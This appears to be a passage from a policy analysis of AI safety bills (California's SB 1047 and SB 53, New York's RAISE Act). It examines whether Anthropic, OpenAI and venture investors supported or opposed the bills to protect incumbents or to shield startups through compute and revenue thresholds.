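Anthropic at first offered to support SB 1047 only if lawmakers amended it. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and what the company had suggested. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs but was not certain. It expected companies like itself to manage the burden, and said the bill would largely exempt smaller ones.

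Anthropic's requests for changes to the bill reveal more than its verdict on it. Anthropic had objected to a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, that would have issued detailed guidance, and to the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers dropped the agency and narrowed the power. Anthropic also wanted looser rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers, but didn't get them. All these changes would have made compliance cheaper for every covered developer, including Anthropic's rivals, whereas a company hoping to price out its rivals should want compliance to cost more.

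One part of the letter does resemble raising rivals' costs. Anthropic wrote that it, Google and OpenAI already had safety protocols like those in the bill, while some other companies did not. A law requiring such protocols would cost the companies without them more. But the bill exempted small firms, so the extra cost would fall on other developers of very large models.

Companies sometimes oppose rules they already follow. OpenAI and Google both opposed the bill, though they also had protocols. A law takes away a company's freedom to drop a practice later, and it lets a prosecutor examine how well the company kept its promises.

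### Why investors in exempt startups objected

Y Combinator organised a letter opposing the bill, and more than 130 startup founders signed it, The Markup reported. The founders argued that the bill could hamper open-source AI and "undermine competition", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024). Few of them can have been planning a $100 million training run, but they and their investors had other reasons to object, some much better than others.

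The weakest objection was that the threshold already covered startups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that the training costs of even early-stage AI startups routinely exceeded $100 million, and cited companies that had raised more than that. But the bill counted only the computing cost of training a particular model, which is much less than a company's total funding. Training also had to use more than 10^26 operations, and Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, noted that no publicly released model had done so. Andreessen Horowitz also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that lower figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

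Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about fine-tuning was stronger. When the firm wrote on 2 August, the bill had a compute test for fine-tuned models but no minimum cost, so a startup could have come under the law as computing got cheaper. The version that reached Newsom covered modified models only if the developer had spent at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Wiener had already added the $100 million cost condition for original models out of concern for startups.

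Startups that would never train a large model still depended on companies that did, so an exemption couldn't protect them from problems at those companies. Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups could suddenly lose a model if the attorney general had it shut down. A developer might also decide that releasing its weights was no longer worth the legal risk, and many small firms would lose their cheapest starting point. Wiener had tried to limit these risks by ending the shutdown duty once a model left its developer's possession, and by reserving a board seat for someone from the open-source community. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill still favoured closed models.

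The bill's opponents worried more about liability than paperwork. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition of trade groups, objected to liability "regardless of culpability", the shutdown rules, and a duty on cloud companies to check their customers. Andreessen Horowitz said a first violation could cost 10% of a model's computing bill and later ones 30%, or $10 million and then $30 million for a $100 million model. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener called this categorically false, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. He also described the liability as narrow, saying the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred and the developer had neglected its safety duties. But Anthropic read the August version as still letting the attorney general ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred.

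Investors also feared that officials would lower the threshold. The bill would have let officials change the compute threshold from 2027, and Andreessen Horowitz saw nothing to stop them from including startups. It compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. The final bill addressed much of this concern by not letting officials change the $100 million figure, which left founders with less reason to worry than the July version had.

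Even a permanent exemption for small companies would have had limited appeal to venture capital firms, because they make most of their money from the few investments that become very large. Andreessen Horowitz had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. Transformer reported that the firm and Y Combinator also owned part of OpenAI, the incumbent that the bill would most obviously have covered. They could have opposed the bill out of concern for startups, a wish to protect OpenAI, or both.

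### Newsom's reason for the veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill for a reason quite different from the investors'. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

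Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it left out small firms, so his veto isn't proof that the bill threatened them. Taken literally, his complaint is an argument for regulating some startups. A law that followed it would have to require tests of small developers' models too, which Transformer expected to hurt startups most. Newsom was also worried about innovation, and he praised California as home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

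A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models. The simplest explanation is that he had objected more to SB 1047's duties than to its threshold. He may also have changed his mind after hearing from the expert group he set up following the veto, whose report SB 53 was meant to put into practice.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and concentrated on transparency, but industry groups still opposed it. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless it was amended. The supporters the committee named were advocacy groups such as Encode Justice and Common Sense Media. The bill did not yet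 have a revenue test.

Lawmakers then added the revenue test, which removed the best argument that the bill would crush small developers. Critics turned to other arguments. When Newsom signed the bill, Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, credited it with taking account of startups but still thought it might entrench the largest companies. His biggest worry was that each state would write its own rules and startups couldn't afford to follow fifty sets of them. That is a reasonable worry about cost, but moving California's revenue figure wouldn't address it. (New York and Illinois have since copied California's definitions, which helps somewhat.)

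Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, the company said it would stop laboratories from quietly abandoning their safety commitments "as competition intensifies". This is a competitive motive of a sort, because a laboratory that intends to keep paying for safety work benefits if its rivals have to pay too. But the rivals Anthropic has in mind are other laboratories with existing commitments, so the benefit doesn't depend on keeping newcomers out.

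OpenAI, by contrast, asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A large company could do either fairly easily and would then have had one less set of rules to follow. In 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI urged California to make SB 53 tougher. It was an incumbent both times, so which side of the threshold it was on can't explain the change.

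The RAISE Act divided people less predictably. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, campaigned against it on behalf of small companies. Jack Clark of Anthropic also criticised the first version in June 2025, warning that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored it, replied that he had written the bill to exclude such companies. Hochul signed the Act in December under an agreement to replace its cost test with California's revenue test. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support for it while asking for a federal law.

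OpenAI's leaders took different positions, which a table with one position per company would not show. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group also backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The group opposed the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who sponsored the Act in the State Assembly.

### The regulatory-capture dispute of October 2025

On 14 October 2025, Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in this debate. He wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state regulation that he said was harming startups. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its regulators, but Sacks used the term more loosely to mean that a company frightens lawmakers into passing rules that suit it.

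Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. He said that Anthropic had supported SB 53 only after years of preferring a federal standard, and that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it made no sense for the company to hurt them.

The point about the exemption is strong, because Sacks's complaint was about startups and SB 53 exempts startups below that figure from its costly duties. The point about customers is weaker. Anthropic has every reason to want startups that build software on Claude to thrive, because they are its customers, but it could still want no startups to train their own models and compete with it.

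Sacks's accusation has a larger gap, because he would need to show how SB 53 keeps competitors out. Complying with the law costs far too little to force out a laboratory that spends billions on chips. He could argue that Anthropic sees SB 53 as a first step toward much heavier rules, and Anthropic's later proposals make that argument more plausible. But an endorsement of SB 53 wouldn't reveal such a plan, if one exists.

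### Requests reveal more than endorsements

A company's endorsement of a law reflects its views on liability, safety, publicity and federal power as well as on the threshold, so its requests for particular changes are easier to interpret. A company that wanted to hold back challengers would ask for a low revenue threshold, duties with high fixed costs and perhaps an exemption for models already on the market.

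Anthropic's proposals for revenue thresholds don't consistently follow that pattern. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), Anthropic suggested covering developers with annual revenue of around $100 million, or with research or capital spending of around $1 billion, and asked startups for their views. A $100 million threshold would have covered the growing companies most likely to threaten Anthropic. SB 53 set the figure at $500 million, and Anthropic still praised the exemption for smaller companies. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law also uses $500 million.

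The duties Anthropic supports have become heavier, though, and the outside evaluators and security programme in that proposal are the kinds of fixed costs that could keep new entrants out. Massachusetts lawmakers have considered making big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with other large technology companies about that plan. Whether three outside evaluations a year would protect Anthropic from new laboratories depends on where the revenue threshold is set, so the threshold deserves more attention than which companies support or oppose the bill.

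Anthropic's critics also disagree about what kind of law would serve its interests. Sacks thinks the federal bill it drafted in 2026 covers too many companies. Hashim thinks the same draft is too weak, and that it reads like a victory for Anthropic's business interests over its safety concerns. Weak duties would save Anthropic money but do little to keep competitors out. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying the draft left out some of what the company wants in law. A draft like this may show what a company thinks Congress will accept more than what the company would choose.

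Appenzeller and Perault, writing for Andreessen Horowitz in 2025, asked lawmakers to use revenue thresholds, and SB 53 adopted one that year. The firm gave the law some credit for this but still objected to it. That suggests the firm cared about the threshold but cared more about something else, such as state regulation of AI development in general. Its opposition to a bill is therefore poor evidence that the bill's threshold is in the wrong place.

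Shifts in companies' positions would be clearer evidence if lawmakers had moved a threshold and changed nothing else, but that did not happen with any of these bills. California raised SB 53's revenue figure in the same weeks that it removed audits and cut the maximum fine, and New York adopted its revenue test while rewriting the whole Act. A company that became more supportive of either law could have been responding to any of those changes.
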